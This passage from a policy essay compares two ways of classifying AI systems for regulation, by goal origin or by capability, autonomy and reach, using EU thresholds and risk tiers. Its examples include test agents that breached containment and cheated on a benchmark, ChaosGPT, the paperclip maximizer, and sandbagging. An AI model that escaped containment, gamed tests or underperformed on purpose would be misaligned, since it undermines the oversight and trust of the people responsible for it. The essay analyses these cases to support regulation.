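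| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each dimension helps with a different decision. More autonomous agents need closer monitoring, and more effective ones need stronger safety measures. Agents with complex goals need better methods of inspection because it is harder to check whether they are doing what people want. An agent's generality affects whether a regulator for one industry can manage the risks or broader rules are necessary.

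The dimensions also have to be considered together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think full autonomy is desirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned. AlphaGo can therefore be fairly autonomous without much danger. The scheme is also far from a measure of optimization strength, since AlphaGo beat the best human players but has the lowest efficacy of the four systems.

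Efficacy is hard to rate for agents that act on computer networks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, physical ones and mediated ones, where an agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that breaks into a company's servers fits none of these categories well. The servers are real and the damage may last, but the agent has no body and doesn't need a person to act for it. Claude's score of 3 reflects a compromise, because Claude works mostly through people but can also operate a computer directly.

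Goal origin has a small role in this classification, since the top level of goal complexity includes generating goals. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat this as an ability rather than a fact about any particular goal, so an agent could reach the top level and still spend all its time on assigned work.

### Five cases classified both ways

Classifying AI systems by the origin of their goals can rank them very differently from classifying them by capability, autonomy and reach. Suppose a regulator using the first approach gives most scrutiny to systems with hostile assigned goals or goals that no person chose. A regulator using the second gives most scrutiny to systems that already affect many people, or that are capable and autonomous enough to gain such reach on their own.

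| System | Origin of the goal | Scrutiny by origin | Capability, autonomy and reach | Scrutiny by capability, autonomy and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Assigned and openly hostile | High | Low, high, low | Low |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Assigned as a proxy | Low | Low, low, very high | High |
| OpenAI's test agents | Assigned, trained-in and adopted from other agents | Low before the test | High, high, low as planned | High |
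| Idle agent that designed a search algorithm | Arguably self-generated | High | Moderate, high, very low | Low |
| Paperclip maximizer | Assigned or trained-in, depending on the version | Low or high | Extreme, full, worldwide | Highest |

Classifying AI systems by the origin of their goals puts ChaosGPT near the top of the risk scale because its user gave it hostile instructions, though it achieved almost nothing. Classifying it by capability, autonomy and reach gives it a low rating. That rating is more accurate but could quickly become outdated, because anyone could have given the same instructions to a similar program with a stronger model and more tools. A regulator would therefore have to reassess the program whenever its model or tools changed. The hostile instructions would still be a good reason to investigate the user.

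A test based on where the goal came from would miss the feed, because a company chose its objective and getting people to respond to posts isn't sinister. A test of general capability would miss it too. It might even count as harmless under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, because it performs one narrow task and their efficacy scores don't include the number of people affected. They do suggest adding the scale of impact, and they note that efficacy can jump when a service has hundreds of millions of users. The EU regulates feeds mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

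How a regulator combines the ratings also matters. Suppose the feed scores 1 for capability, 1 for autonomy and 5 for reach, while the idle agent scores 3, 5 and 1. The averages are:

feed: (1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3

idle agent: (3 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3

Averaging the ratings for capability, autonomy and reach would give more scrutiny to an agent studying how ants find food than to a feed that affects a billion people. Multiplying the ratings makes the error worse, with the agent scoring 15 and the feed 5. Great reach should justify scrutiny even if the other ratings are low.

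OpenAI's test agents would have looked safe to a regulator who considered only their assigned exercise or only their planned reach, which was limited to test software. The best warning was their ability to find unknown security flaws, which let them extend that reach. Counting users would not have helped, since the most capable model had not been released. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the EU's rules exclude models they keep in-house, and California's law explicitly covers risks from internal use.

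Low scrutiny was appropriate for the idle agent because it had no internet access and made no attempt to gain power. A regulator concerned about the origin of goals would still examine it first, since it came closest to choosing its own. If someone gave a much stronger agent the same freedom and control over a laboratory, its plans would be harder to predict because there would be no instruction to inspect. That is a reason to test what the agent tends to do before granting it access.

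A paperclip maximizer that can convert the planet into factories belongs in the highest risk class, wherever its goal came from. Classifying by origin would separate Bostrom's version, whose goal is assigned, from Yudkowsky's, whose goal emerges from training, although both do the same damage. It is harder to say when a regulator would notice the danger. At first, the machine might look like an ordinary factory controller with access to one building, and a classification made then would be useless later. The example is imaginary and the machine's power is assumed, so it can't show that regulators would recognise such a system in time.

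### Whether the thresholds select the right systems

Computing power becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the EU's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, many models that are no longer near the frontier will also exceed that threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models and include unremarkable ones.

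The Commission has the power and duty to update the threshold when necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but that it had made no commitment. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of ordinary models above it is a reason to raise it, so no single new figure will solve both problems.

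The best defence of the threshold is that developers can estimate the computation before training begins, and a model can't lower the figure by performing badly on purpose. A developer above the threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. The second safeguard is weaker, because the Commission first has to learn that the model exists and suspect that it is dangerous.

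Another objection is that a model's ability is a poor guide to how likely it is to misbehave. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but misbehaved much less often in the company's tests, so ranking risk by ability would rate the better-behaved model as riskier. But ability is still useful for deciding which models to monitor closely. Suppose 20 models could cause severe harm, five of them have a dangerous tendency, and tests detect such tendencies 80% of the time. If regulators closely monitored only the models that failed the tests, they would leave out one dangerous model on average. Monitoring all 20 would cover that model too.

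*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of ability show only the minimum a system can do and may miss unexpected strengths in a system with uneven skills. The paper recommends also considering who will use the system and what defences exist. A model that can explain how to attack old hospital software is more dangerous if criminals can use it and the hospitals cannot fix the flaw. A regulator can therefore sometimes reduce the danger by improving the defences without changing the model.

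Ratings of autonomy can become inaccurate when people stop checking a system's output. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, give the example of credit-scoring programs that officially only advised human reviewers but came to make the decisions in practice as the reviewers increasingly deferred to them. An agent that must ask for approval is similarly autonomous if its user approves everything unread. Regulators could check how often users reject an agent's proposals, though a low rejection rate may also mean that the proposals are good. Adding a few deliberately bad proposals would help to tell the difference.

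Engin and Hand want regulators to adjust their categories as authority, autonomy and accountability shift. They compare this to a bank that keeps the same credit scores but changes the score it requires as economic conditions change. They concede that changing the categories too often would create uncertainty for companies. A reasonable compromise would be to review the categories on a fixed schedule, with extra reviews when a system gains a major ability or new access.

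Broad thresholds can also burden harmless systems, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Procedures that a giant company can afford may be excessive for a small one whose model is years behind the best.

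Suppose 50 models exceed the threshold, only ten could do severe harm, and a full assessment costs $1 million per model. Assessing the other 40 wastes $40 million. A higher threshold would cost more than it saved if it also excluded one of the ten, and that model had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage that an assessment would prevent. The expected loss from missing it would be $100 million. A short preliminary check could avoid most of the waste. If it cost $50,000 per model and reliably identified the ten, checking all 50 and fully assessing those ten would cost $12.5 million instead of $50 million.

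### Setting scrutiny first and tracing origin second

A two-step scheme can combine the two approaches. Capability, autonomy and reach would determine how closely people examine and monitor a system. If testing or use then revealed a problem, the goal's origin would help them choose a remedy.

For the first step, regulators could use risk tiers like those Caputo and colleagues describe, which combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In one of their illustrations, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might not be. Companies would decide in advance what protections each tier requires and reassess each system repeatedly, from before training until after release. They could move a system to a lower tier by reducing its risk, for example by cutting off its internet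 access, if the system couldn't restore the connection.

OpenAI's July 2026 tests illustrate how the steps would fit together. The agents' abilities and autonomy would have put them in a high tier despite their narrow task, so the company would have needed strong containment and people ready to stop the runs. After the break-ins, investigators would have traced the agents' goals to their sources. The company would need to fix the benchmark to address impossible tasks, and change the rewards to address a habit of cheating learned in training. It could limit messages between agents and teach them to check who has authority to address goals they adopted from one another. Fixing only the benchmark would leave the habit of cheating in place for the next hard task.

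The engagement-ranked feed's reach alone would justify scrutiny in the first step. If investigators then found that the feed spread insults because the company had weighted replies ten times as heavily as likes, the company could change that weight and wouldn't need to retrain the program to respect human values.

Current EU practice somewhat resembles this scheme. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and issued its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the loss-of-control incidents. The Commission asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the breach had affected the EU,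 and what the companies had changed since. The companies can't answer the last question well without some account of why their models misbehaved.

Some researchers would use autonomy to decide responsibility too, which would make the origin of a system's goals matter less. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for allocating liability. Responsibility would stay mostly with the user at the lowest levels and shift toward developers as the user loses control. The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driver's seat isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

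Holding users less responsible when an agent is more autonomous makes sense if the user's request is innocent. A passenger who asks for a lift to the station shouldn't be responsible for the car running a red light. But the user of an agent may ask it to commit fraud, whereas a passenger rarely causes harm by choosing a destination. A more autonomous agent leaves the user with less to do, so a rule based only on autonomy could shift blame away from the person who wanted the crime. Courts would still need to know where the goal came from, though the developer might share the blame for failing to build in safeguards.

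The steps can't be completely separate either. If investigators trace a problem to training, regulators should increase scrutiny of every copy of the model. If the problem came from one user's instruction, regulators may only need to deal with that user. When investigators can't identify the source, the safest course is to limit the system's access while developers test several remedies, which could be expensive if many people depend on the system.

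People can use the scheme without first settling the redundancy claim. If origin adds nothing once a system's strength, goal and access are known, leaving it out of the first step loses no information about danger. If origin does add something, propensity tests should recover part of it, because they can reveal harmful tendencies from training. The greatest difficulty is a tendency that appears only outside the tests. Neither a model's computing power nor its number of users would reveal it, and investigators might not discover its origin until it had caused harm.
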